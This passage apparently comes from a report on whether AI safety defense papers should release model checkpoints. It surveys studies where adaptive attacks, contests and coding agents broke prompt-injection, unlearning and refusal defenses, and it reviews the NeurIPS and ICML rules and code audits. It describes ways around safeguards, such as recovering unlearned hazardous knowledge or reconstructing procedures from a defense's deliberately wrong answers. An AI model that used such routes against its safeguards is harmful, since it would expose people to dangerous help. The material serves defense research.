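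| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the input stops the model repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compare two runs of the same task | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

Circuit Breakers uses the same technique as the unlearning method in the imaginary team's paper, but trains it to prevent harmful answers. The technique therefore did badly in two separate studies that tested different claims.

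Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just fooled the automatic scoring. They caution that the success rates can't be compared across defenses, because they followed each paper's own test where they could. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so the results don't measure how much is needed to break each defense.

The re-evaluators could test some defenses without a checkpoint. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching only change the text the model receives, so Nasr and colleagues set them up themselves on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. They also tested Model Armor, a proprietary Google product. For MELON, attack success rose from 76% to 95% once the simulated attacker knew the paper and the implementation.

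Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tasks and defenses, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time, often with only limited information about the system. The researchers urge defense authors to publish their code and give people an easy way to query the defended system.

Gradient-based attacks proved unreliable against language models in the re-evaluation, which recommends methods that work directly on text. This weakens the case for requiring weights with every defense paper. When a paper claims only that a model resists hostile prompts, a stable query interface with a generous query limit might have exposed most of the failures the re-evaluation reported.

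Greater access can still help. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) replicated defenses themselves and saved checkpoints during training. These checkpoints helped them raise attack success against SecAlign from near zero to 96%.

### The papers that would not run

All of these studies started with a defense that someone could get running. Carlini, Rando and colleagues instead started with the whole literature to build AutoAdvExBench, a collection of image-classifier defenses for testing AI agents. They recorded how much of the literature they lost at each stage.

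They crawled 612,495 papers, almost everything uploaded to arXiv in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern attacks on machine learning. GPT-4o then picked out 1,652 that might be about defending image classifiers. The team made this last filter broad, so many of the 1,652 are not about defenses.

Next, they dropped papers with no link to a code repository and read the rest by hand. They kept 211 that were certainly defenses, had public code and differed enough from one another. The last condition removed many sound papers because dozens of defenses are small variations on one training method. An attack on one would probably work on the others, so the team kept only one or a few.

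They then tried to run the code and, after a few hours of work on each paper, succeeded for 46 of the 211 (22%). Some papers had several defenses and some defenses had more than one implementation, so the final collection contains 51 implementations.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues say they are not calling the other papers wrong. In many cases, they could not assemble the right versions of the software. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions for installing the code or training a new model. A released checkpoint would have removed the need for training, but loading an old checkpoint also requires old software. The ratio of 46 to 1,652, about 3%, is not a reproducibility rate, because most of the drop comes from false positives, papers without code and the deliberate removal of near-duplicates.

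AI agents have reduced the effort that some of this work takes. In early 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the 51 implementations, where a break meant cutting the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. No agent broke any of the 16 that used the first version of the machine learning library TensorFlow. The conference version of the paper, from July 2025, reports break rates of 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for the best combination of agents.

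Those scores are now out of date. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents working without human help invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the best new attack succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while earlier methods succeeded on less than 50%. *Claudini* also reports success against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection.

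The agents had full access to the models' weights, and they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. Cheap agents therefore make a released checkpoint more useful to outsiders. Even in early 2025, one attempt on an AutoAdvExBench defense cost less than four dollars, so finding a working copy of a defense may soon be a bigger obstacle than attacking it.

### Defenses that held up

A few image defenses have survived repeated adaptive attacks. The best known is adversarial training, which generates new attacks during training and teaches the classifier to withstand them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as still robust in practice, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not protect against other kinds of attack. Randomized smoothing mathematically guarantees that no change to an image within a stated limit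 can break the defense, but that limit is usually smaller than a change people would notice, and the method takes a lot of extra computation.

For language models, the strongest candidate is the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which reportedly withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues released the filtered models, unfiltered models for comparison, the training data and the code.

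The 10,000-step figure comes from the authors' own tests. Three of them had also worked on Che and colleagues' study, so they had relevant experience, but an independent attack would be stronger evidence. They also report that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and that none of their defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The result supports a claim that the model lacks certain knowledge, but not a claim that an attacker cannot get harmful help from it.

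Russinovich instead assumes the attacker will succeed in removing a model's refusals. *Fool's Gold* trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous questions once its refusals are gone. Seven of eight models met criteria he set before seeing the results, and 51% to 90% of their answers after the attack contained a serious error. He also reports ways around the defense. By comparing 64 answers to the same question, an attacker could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on one model, and considerably more on some others.

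Outsiders would have trouble testing a real release of this defense in the usual way, by comparing the defended model with the undefended one. The defense fails if the undefended model is public, because an attacker could use that model instead. Russinovich used models that were already public as stand-ins for his experiments.

Some newer defenses against prompt injection work outside the model and block an agent's actions according to fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking them with full knowledge of the rules. It describes their resistance to strong attacks as an open question.

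### Which defenses outsiders choose

These studies do not give a failure rate for defense papers in general, because nobody chose the defenses at random. Qi and colleagues picked RepNoise and TAR because both papers clearly defined the attacker and what would count as failure. A vaguer paper would have been harder to refute. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, and the AutoAdvExBench team could include only defenses whose code still ran.

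Publication bias probably also leaves the literature with too few reports of defenses that withstood re-evaluation. Carlini, Rando and colleagues observe that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at a time. A researcher who tries and fails to break one good defense has even less to publish.

The studies also overlap, so adding up the failures they report would count some defenses more than once. TAR appears in Qi et al., Che et al. and Kuo et al., and StruQ appears in both studies of prompt injection.

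The bias could run in either direction. Weak defenses are easy to break, and well-documented ones are easy to test, but authors who release a checkpoint may also be more careful or more confident than those who don't. In the AutoAdvExBench count, even if someone broke the defenses in all 46 papers whose code ran, the share of the 211 papers with a breakable defense could be anywhere from 22% to 100%, because the other 165 would remain untested.

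## What NeurIPS and ICML ask of authors

Researchers re-evaluating a defense could settle arguments about it when its authors had released a checkpoint, working code or attack settings. Conferences influence how often authors release these, because they set the conditions for publication. Under the 2026 rules of either NeurIPS or ICML, the imaginary team could keep its model entirely private and still publish its claim that the hazardous biology knowledge is gone.

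### How the NeurIPS rules developed

NeurIPS started a reproducibility program in 2019, with a code submission policy, a challenge for the research community and a reproducibility checklist. In 2020 it added broader impact statements and a separate ethics review. The 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, combined these concerns in one form, which they describe in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021). Authors had told them they wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The chairs hoped to place "minimal burden on authors", so most of the questions were about whether a paper discloses something, and "no" was an acceptable answer in some cases.

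The NeurIPS checklist has become a little stricter since 2021. Authors could then leave it out of the final version of an accepted paper, but NeurIPS now publishes it with the paper. Giving reasons for answers was also optional in 2021. In its 2026 template, NeurIPS asks for one or two sentences of explanation after every answer, although these are still optional under its separate guidelines.

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS adopted Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code*, a guide that draws on more than 200 machine learning repositories, and recommended but did not require its checklist. The current NeurIPS code guidelines still link to the guide, which encourages authors to release trained models so that readers can see the results are credible without retraining them.

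### The checklist questions

The NeurIPS paper template includes a checklist of 16 questions, and authors answer each with yes, no or N/A. If they delete the checklist, the conference rejects the paper without review.

The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope. NeurIPS adds that claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalize. A reviewer could already object to the imaginary team's paper on this basis, because the claim that "the hazardous knowledge is gone" goes well beyond what a table of multiple-choice scores can support.

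Authors state whether the paper discloses "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results", whether or not they release code and data. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably, but authors can justify a "yes" in many ways, such as by giving detailed instructions, providing access to a hosted model or releasing a checkpoint. Every submission must provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which depends on the contribution. For a new algorithm, the paper should make clear how to reproduce it. For a new model, authors should give others either access to the model or a way to rebuild it.

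The imaginary team can pick whichever option is easiest. It has an unlearning method, so it can present its contribution as an algorithm and describe the steps to reproduce it. Even if it presented the unlearned Llama as a new model, instructions for rebuilding it would be enough. An outsider who then broke the rebuilt model would face the attribution problem, because the team could blame the rebuild.

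The NeurIPS checklist guidelines allow access to closed models to be limited, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". A query interface could meet this condition, although it would not let outsiders try a fine-tuning attack.

The next question is whether the paper provides "open access to the data and code". NeurIPS encourages authors to share both but accepts a "no", and its guidelines give "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code unless code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new open-source benchmark. The question does not cover model weights.

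A later question concerns "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and asks authors for a best effort. Because the question is about release, a team that keeps its model private can answer N/A, which officially means that the paper poses no such risks.

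The imaginary team could fill in the relevant parts of the form as follows and still keep its checkpoint private.

| Checklist topic | An answer the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Yes. The paper gives the training recipe and all settings. |
| Open access to data and code | No. The code is available, but only registered researchers can get the passages to forget. |
| Error bars | Yes, if the team trains with several seeds. NeurIPS also accepts "no" when the computation would cost too much. |
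| Computing resources | Yes. The paper lists the hardware and running time. |
| Safeguards | N/A. The team releases no model. |
| Existing assets | Yes. The paper names the exact version of Llama and its license. |
| New assets | Yes. The team documents its code. |

Two of these answers would help someone test the defense. The entry on existing assets identifies the base model, which outsiders need for comparison. Under computing resources, NeurIPS also asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs. A large gap might suggest that the team trained many versions and kept the best one, but readers couldn't tell from GPU hours how many versions there were or how the team chose among them.

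### The Code of Ethics

Authors must also state on the checklist whether their research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards for controlled use, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before getting access. NeurIPS also expects every submission to come with enough information to reproduce the results, which "can include" model weights. Authors who release artifacts should make the information needed to understand them accessible, including weights, "to enable external scrutiny and auditing".

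The code has no rule for cases where safety and reproducibility conflict. The passage on controlled release gives little support to a team that wants to withhold a model, because it is about how to share a risky model and does not explicitly permit keeping one back. A critic who wants the model would not have a strong case under the sentence on reproduction either. Weights are one item in a list that ends with "and/or", so a description of the computing resources might be enough. The auditing passage applies only to authors who have decided to release something.

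According to the handbook, NeurIPS may investigate a suspected violation at any time, including after the conference, and may revoke a paper's publication status. But the handbook's measures on release and reproduction are presented as proposals, so a team seems very unlikely to lose its paper for describing a model thoroughly without releasing its weights.

### Fitting a model into 100 megabytes

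NeurIPS "strongly" encourages authors to submit code if a main contribution depends on an experiment. The submission should include the training and evaluation code and a list of the other software it needs, and ideally the code should run as submitted. Authors whose code cannot run on its own must explain why, for example because it needs specialized hardware or paid software that isn't the paper's contribution. The examples don't include the danger of releasing the code, though the list is not exhaustive.

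Everything must fit in the 100-megabyte ZIP file, and the imaginary team's 16-gigabyte checkpoint is 160 times that size. The file has room for 50 million weights at two bytes each, or about 0.6% of the model. Storing each weight in half a byte would shrink the checkpoint to 4 gigabytes, which is still 40 times the limit, and reviewers would receive a slightly different model from the one in the paper.

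A small adapter file might fit, however. The team's method trains add-on components and leaves Llama's original weights alone. A common type of add-on, called a low-rank adapter, stores the change to a grid of weights as two much thinner grids. If the original grid has m rows and n columns, the adapter needs r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n, where r is a small number that the team chooses, known as the rank. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with seven large grids in each, and the rows and columns of those seven add up to 81,920. With a rank of 16 throughout, the adapter contains:

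16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 42 million numbers, or about 84 megabytes at two bytes each

Reviewers could reconstruct the team's model by downloading the public Llama model and adding the 84-megabyte file. At rank 32, or with four bytes per number, the file would be about 168 megabytes and would exceed the size limit. Defenses that change all of a model's weights can't be shared as a small add-on file like this.

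The guidelines allow anonymous links to large datasets but don't mention checkpoints. A team that hosted its full model elsewhere would have to do so by 6 May, the deadline NeurIPS set for both the paper and all supplementary material.

### What ICML asks

ICML's 2026 author instructions contain no equivalent of the NeurIPS checklist. In 2024, ICML gave authors a list of questions to check their papers against and asked reviewers to treat it as one factor in their evaluations. The ICML call for papers now requires an impact statement on ethical aspects and consequences for society. It includes a sentence that authors may copy word for word if their paper raises nothing unusual. A team writing about hazardous biology should probably say more, since ICML notes that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

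NeurIPS and ICML both encourage authors to submit code, but ICML also considers reproducibility and the "easy availability of code" when it decides on a paper. Its call for papers requires authors to support their claims with "reproducible experiments", sound theory or both. Reviewers don't have to open the supplement, so code can count in a paper's favor even if no reviewer has looked at it.

In 2026, ICML began publishing the original submission of every accepted paper, including the supplementary material, on OpenReview, the website that handles its reviewing. This makes it risky to put a model in the supplement. If a paper is rejected, its authors can choose whether to publish the submission. The final version has no supplement, so authors who want to offer corrected code or data must link to an archive.

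If the imaginary team put its 84-megabyte adapter in the supplement and ICML accepted the paper, the adapter would become public. This would probably do little harm, because anyone can already download the undefended Llama model. The harm could be greater if the team had started from a more capable private model, or had included copies that it fine-tuned on dangerous text to test its defense. ICML's instructions offer no way to show such a file only to reviewers. Authors who use an anonymous code repository instead must put the link in a text file inside the supplement, so the link would become public too.

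### Confidentiality during review

NeurIPS tells reviewers to keep submitted code and data strictly confidential, use them only for reviewing and share them with no one. ICML also forbids its reviewers to distribute code or use it for anything but reviewing. The two conferences' policies differ after acceptance. NeurIPS promises in its handbook to publish the reviews, meta-reviews and discussion of an accepted paper, but does not list the original supplement. In its 2025 guidance, NeurIPS allowed authors to revise the supplement for the final version, so a team could have removed a sensitive file.

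NeurIPS therefore comes closer to offering a private way to submit a hazardous checkpoint, but with little security. Several reviewers, whose identities the authors would not know, would download the file to their own machines, and the handbook has no special storage rules for dangerous files. Gated access at least involves checking each person's identity and purpose before they receive the model. A promise of confidentiality seems too weak for a model that could help someone make a weapon, though it may be enough for unpublished code, where the main worry is that a reviewer will steal an idea.

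The confidentiality rules also limit which tools reviewers can use. NeurIPS reviewers may not give submitted code to any "unsanctioned" language model. In a 2026 experiment, the conference planned to let main-track reviewers use a model it supplies through OpenReview for some of their papers and to bar them from using any language model for the rest. The ban on unsanctioned models makes no exception for running the submitted model itself, though the organizers almost certainly did not intend to forbid that. The ban does appear to rule out giving the code and checkpoint to a coding agent and asking it to break the defense, which has become one of the easiest ways to test a defense.

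ICML has two policies on using language models in reviewing, and matches papers with reviewers according to which policy each will accept. One prohibits them. The other lets reviewers give a submission to a model they run themselves, or to one that keeps data only for a limited time and does not train on it, but only to understand the paper, find related work and polish their writing. They may not ask the model to identify weaknesses, so a reviewer who had an agent attack the defense would probably break this rule as well.

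### What reviewers can do about missing artifacts

NeurIPS reviewers treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. The handbook tells them that a "no" answer is typically not grounds for rejection and that they should reward authors who are open about limitations. Authors may not leave critical experiments to the supplement, because the paper must stand on its own. NeurIPS warns reviewers who want to run the code that nobody has vetted it, and advises them to use an isolated container, a virtual machine or a cloud computer cut off from the network.

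Reviewers exercise their discretion mainly through the overall score. The main-track review forms have no separate question about artifacts, but both conferences give "inadequate reproducibility" as an example of a flaw that warrants a 2, or reject. The forms therefore allow one reviewer to give a defense paper with no checkpoint a 2 for that reason and another to give it a 5 because the recipe is clear.

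Reviewers cannot easily get the model during the review. NeurIPS authors may send a link only if reviewers ask for code, and it is unclear whether a checkpoint counts as code. ICML does not expect reviewers to follow outside links in an author's reply.

Ethics reviewers at both conferences can comment on a paper, but only the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. The categories on the forms are mostly about harm. Those at NeurIPS include safety and security, privacy, and discrimination, and ICML has similar options as well as research integrity and "other". Reviewers can easily flag a paper for releasing too much, but neither form has a category for evidence that the authors withheld, so a reviewer who thinks a team released too little has to argue this in an ordinary review.

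### A NeurIPS track that requires release

NeurIPS is much stricter in its Evaluations and Datasets track, which takes papers whose main contribution is a dataset or a way of testing AI systems. NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track, formerly Datasets and Benchmarks, when it widened the track's scope.

Authors in this track must make new datasets accessible to every reviewer at submission, without requiring reviewers to contact the lead researcher. NeurIPS also requires code when the main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a benchmark suite or a data generator, "whose functionality must be inspected in order to evaluate the scientific claims". Noncompliance can lead to desk rejection. If a paper is accepted, its authors must make the code and data public by the deadline for the final version.

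The organizers have ways to enforce this. After the 2026 deadline, they checked datasets for a required metadata file and desk-rejected papers that clearly lacked a valid one. Reviewers of dataset papers receive an automated report on whether the links work. Authors who submit no code must explain why in a separate field, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to judge whether the paper has enough detail for them to assess its claims without it. The guidance for papers about evaluation tools is "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided".

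The track's FAQ also lists exceptions (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors can keep part of a dataset secret, for example to stop future models from training on the test questions, as long as the public part is the main contribution. They can also share data with reviewers through a private link and wait until the final version to publish it. If they never publish it, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the proceedings.

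NeurIPS also allows gated access, but only when it serves the public good, as with sensitive medical data. The access procedure must already exist, be open to a large section of the public, provide the data quickly and be guaranteed to last for many years. The FAQ's example is PhysioNet, a medical data repository that admits anyone who has learned and accepted its rules on handling data about people. Authors declare the restriction when they submit, and NeurIPS checks that it is necessary and that the procedure is open and efficient. NeurIPS may desk-reject papers that use the exception for other reasons.

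This allowance for restricted access is the closest NeurIPS comes to a hazard exception, but it addresses a different problem. PhysioNet's procedure protects the patients in the records, and it works well if most applicants are admitted. Access controls on a model that could help with biological weapons would have to keep some people out, which is hard to reconcile with openness to a large section of the public. The procedures would transfer more easily. Authors would declare the restriction at submission, someone would check it, and misuse would carry a penalty.

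The team's checkpoint would fit on any of the four hosting platforms that NeurIPS prefers. Each accepts datasets of at least 200 gigabytes, more than twelve times the checkpoint's size.

NeurIPS requires code in the Evaluations and Datasets track because reviewers must inspect a benchmark suite to evaluate claims about it. The same reasoning applies to a model that supposedly resists fine-tuning, but defense papers usually go to the main track because their main contribution is a method. A toolkit for attacking defenses would have to include working code in the Evaluations and Datasets track, while the defenses it attacks could be accepted to the main track without any. Authors cannot submit a paper to both tracks or switch it between them later.

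A checkpoint rule would be harder for NeurIPS to enforce. A program can test whether a link works and whether a metadata file is valid, but confirming that a checkpoint produced the numbers in a paper requires running the model. In this track too, the organizers let reviewers decide how closely to check.

### The reproducibility track

Outsiders can present failed defenses in the new track for reproducibility papers. NeurIPS runs the track as an experiment with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has published such studies for years. A journal has already reviewed each paper, so the challenge's committee checks only whether it suits the track. NeurIPS does not include the papers in its proceedings.

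NeurIPS "strongly" recommends that these authors share their code, but does not require it. It asks them to deposit the code with Software Heritage, an archive that gives source code a permanent identifier, and to link to it from the paper. The call has no such instructions for model weights. A team that rebuilt a defense and broke it could therefore publish without releasing the rebuilt model, and the original authors could not check whether the rebuild was faulty.

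The studies must concern work published from 2025 onward, so a new study that re-tests only the RMU unlearning method, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, would not qualify. The call also doesn't require the original authors to help, so anyone re-testing a defense for this track has to work with whatever its authors chose to release.

### No checkpoint rule for defense claims

Neither NeurIPS nor ICML asks for a checkpoint when a paper makes a defense claim. In the NeurIPS main track, releasing weights is one of several ways to make a result reproducible, and ICML's author instructions do not mention weights. Neither conference specifically asks authors to state which attacks the defense should withstand and how many resources the attacker may use, although a careful answer to the NeurIPS questions on claims and limitations would cover some of this.

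Both conferences have good reason to keep their rules general. They publish everything from mathematical proofs to weather forecasting, and a checkpoint requirement would make no sense for most theory papers. But NeurIPS already asks authors to choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers apply different criteria to each. For instance, they may not penalize a theory paper for lacking experiments, and they hold papers on negative results to a high standard of originality. Most defense papers would come under the "General" type, whose criteria mention reproducibility only as a mark of clear writing.

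NeurIPS and ICML let authors withhold a checkpoint without asking permission, so authors never have to give a reason. Some security conferences, by contrast, require artifacts and review requests to withhold them. At NeurIPS and ICML, a team that withholds its model because it could help someone build a weapon might give the same checklist answers as a team that suspects its defense would fail within a week of outside testing.

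## What authors answer and what reviewers check

*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an unlearning method. The researchers shared their code but published no models, and they answered the NeurIPS checklist, included at the end of the paper, much as the imaginary team might. Most of their answers follow the rules but do little to help an outsider find out whether the unlearning would survive an attack.

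### One unlearning paper's checklist

WAGLE selects which weights an unlearning method should change. It estimates how much each weight contributes to what the model should forget, on the condition that the model keeps its other abilities, and limits the changes to the most influential weights. Jia and colleagues tested it with several unlearning methods on benchmarks that included WMDP, using models with about 7 billion weights.

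| Checklist topic | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Yes | The introduction summarizes the contributions |
| Limitations | Yes | An appendix discusses them |
| Reproducibility | Yes | The paper describes the experiments |
| Open access to data and code | Yes | The supplement contains the code |
| Error bars | No | Results are averages of six runs, owing to limited computing resources |
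| Safeguards | N/A | The paper is about unlearning and publishes no datasets or models |
| Existing assets and licenses | Yes | The paper cites the sources of its code and data |
| New assets | Yes | The supplement contains the code and instructions |

The authors also put the code on GitHub, which NeurIPS did not require. They gave the safeguards answer that the form allows for any team that keeps its model private. The form has no follow-up question about how anyone else could verify the unlearning without the model.

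The limitations appendix discusses how many weights to change and how to estimate their influence, but it doesn't mention attackers. The paper's review of earlier work does note that other researchers had extracted "unlearned" knowledge with jailbreaks and with information placed in the prompt. Jia and colleagues respond that unlearning is hard enough even without such adversaries, which is a reasonable position for a paper about choosing weights. But the abstract says that WAGLE "can erase the undesired content", and a developer could easily read that as a promise that nobody will recover it.

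The missing error bars matter too. If someone rebuilds a WAGLE model and breaks it, readers can't tell whether that model was typical without knowing how much the original six runs varied.

WAGLE is one paper, picked because its reason for answering N/A is so explicit. It can't show how many defense papers give the same answer.

An open-code answer can also hide a basic limit on what a method protects against. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, link to public code for a method that leaves the original model unchanged. They insert a small trained matrix U just before the model's last layer to filter out information about the data it should forget. If g is the original model up to that point and h is the last layer, the two versions are:

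original model: h(g(x))
unlearned model: h(UUᵀg(x))

Anyone with the whole model can delete the matrix and recover the original. That would be a serious flaw in a model with public weights, but it isn't one if a company keeps its model private and uses the method to honor requests to delete personal data, which is the main use Fang and colleagues have in mind. Authors could truthfully answer "Yes, the code is open" in both cases, so a reader would learn more from one sentence about what the attacker can access.

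### An AI assistant for the checklist

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, collected a much larger set of completed forms. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, they invited authors to try a tool built on GPT-4. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, the tool gave GPT-4 the official guidelines, the authors' answer and justification, and the text of the paper. GPT-4 returned comments and a score, neither of which was shown to reviewers. Authors made 234 submissions to the tool, covering 184 papers.

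Most answers were "yes", but a significant share of authors chose N/A for safeguards, and a notable number answered "no" on code and data or on error bars. These authors were volunteers from every area of machine learning, and many of their papers probably had no risky model to release, which made the safeguards question irrelevant. On the form, N/A covers both these papers and any whose authors kept a risky model private.

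The tool rated every submission "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half of the submissions got that rating on 12 or more, so a program chair could hardly use it to identify forms that were filled out carelessly.

Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. Among the 52 responses that described problems, the most common complaints were inaccuracy (20) and excessive strictness (14). In one case, GPT-4 treated a paper as involving human subjects because it discussed "interpretability".

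Much of the improvement was in the checklist answers. Authors submitted 40 of the papers twice, and they rewrote at least one justification for 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. In 35 survey responses, authors described their planned changes. Fourteen planned to explain their checklist answers better, six to add details about experiments, data or computing, and two to correct a wrong answer. Goldberg and colleagues had announced the tool only eight days before the abstract deadline, so authors had little time for new experiments.

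Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat. They had an AI model rewrite the justifications, and the tool became significantly more lenient even when the new justifications contained fabrications. The tool did not follow links, so it could only compare the authors' answers with their paper. A confident sentence about thorough testing in a defense paper might therefore pass the tool's check even if the testing was poor.

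### Whether readers agree on the answers

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared how people and a language model fill in the checklist. Five people labeled about 80 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024, roughly 20 each, with some overlap to measure agreement. Gemini 3.0 Flash then answered the same questions from the PDFs.

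Wielinga removed the authors' checklists from the papers before giving them to Gemini, so that the answers wouldn't influence it. The study therefore measures whether readers find the same things in a paper, not whether the authors answered honestly.

The human readers agreed almost perfectly on several questions, including whether a paper's claims match its contributions and whether it discusses limitations. Gemini matched them more than 94% of the time on those questions. It matched them much less often on broader impacts (about 65%) and licenses (47%), partly because it couldn't open the supplements and code repositories that contained some of the information. On broader impacts, it often answered "no" just because a paper had no section with that title.

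Wielinga measured human agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When nearly every paper gets the same answer, a single disagreement can pull kappa down to zero. Some low scores in the thesis reflect this, so Wielinga also reports agreement as a plain percentage.

Agreement about claims offers limited reassurance for defense papers, because two readers can agree that a table supports the claim that a model has forgotten something, even when an attack that isn't in the paper would refute it.

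### What audits of the code found

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an AI agent called AuditOwl to check papers against their code. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. The agent looked for the code behind each result and noted where the code and the paper disagreed. A second pass then tried to refute each finding.

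AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. For only 8% of papers, it found the code for every result it traced. Authors can therefore answer "yes" on open code when much of the code behind their tables is missing, although under the checklist guidelines they should state which experiments their scripts leave out.

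Eleven machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong and another 8.3% trivial. So most of the discrepancies it reports are real, though this review doesn't show how many AuditOwl missed. Iversen and colleagues say that volunteer reviewers often lack the time to study an unfamiliar codebase, and that checklist answers therefore go largely unverified.

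SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited ICML 2026 papers by running their experiments. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the audit. SAI's agents examined all 168 papers selected for talks, about 0.7% of submissions. Of these 168 papers, 104 had open code. SAI completed 105 full reproductions, confirming more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight.

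程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts the same 34 and eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share above 80% is 8% or 9%, depending on the total used. 程 also warns against treating a failed reproduction as fraud. Many repositories lacked key files or depended on software that no longer worked, and four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

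One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but in the checkpoint its authors released, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. SAI could not have found this difference without the checkpoint.

Few reviewers could do this kind of work themselves. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 of them at more than $100,000.

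### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

The largest public attempt to rerun conference papers took place from July 15 to August 2, 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, organized it with AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to choose an accepted paper, have a coding agent work on it, and publish a "logbook" of what happened.

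The challenge broke each paper into its major claims and gave each claim its own logbook page for commands, code and results. In its guide, Hugging Face told agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper had no code, data or checkpoint. It also told them to run at least one substantial experiment for each claim where feasible, and to label anything much smaller a "toy".

A language model then read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. Hugging Face's scoring rules gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy reproduction, and none for an inconclusive result. The organizers promised to check the winning entries themselves. They also gave $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and applied, a small fraction of the $8,900 that a typical reproduction costs.

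Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about a third of the papers ICML accepted. The automated judge marked at least one claim as verified in 51% of these papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the inconclusive results came from missing artifacts or from tests that were too small. By comparison, the human-reviewed reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026 accepted 16 papers, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026).

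Participants found some important problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code optimized something different from what its mathematics described, and an evaluation distorted by the blank tokens that pad short texts. The organizers contacted authors, who confirmed several problems and began correcting them. But some of the supposed falsifications turned out to be wrong on review.

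The logbooks varied enormously in what they tested:

- *Reproduction logbook* used the datasets and checkpoints that a paper's authors had released. It reports five claims verified and one falsified. The falsified claim was that a certain kind of reward both reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning. Shortcuts did become rarer, but on one hard test the success rate fell from 43% to 3% or less.
- *Falsification logbook* declares all six claims of another paper false without running a model. It rechecks the arithmetic in the paper's own tables, which took a few seconds on an ordinary processor. For instance, a drop the paper gives as 45% comes out at about 35%.
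- JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, took on a paper about processing long texts in segments. The logbook instead reports how Claude Haiku 4.5 did on ten math problems, and labels the result toy-scale. It is hard to see what that says about the paper.

The scoring rewarded volume. ProCreations finished second on the leaderboard before the organizers' final checks, with 352 logbooks that counted, or more than 18 papers per day of the challenge. Another user reconstructed the leaderboard and, in a forum reply to ProCreations, reported 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another.

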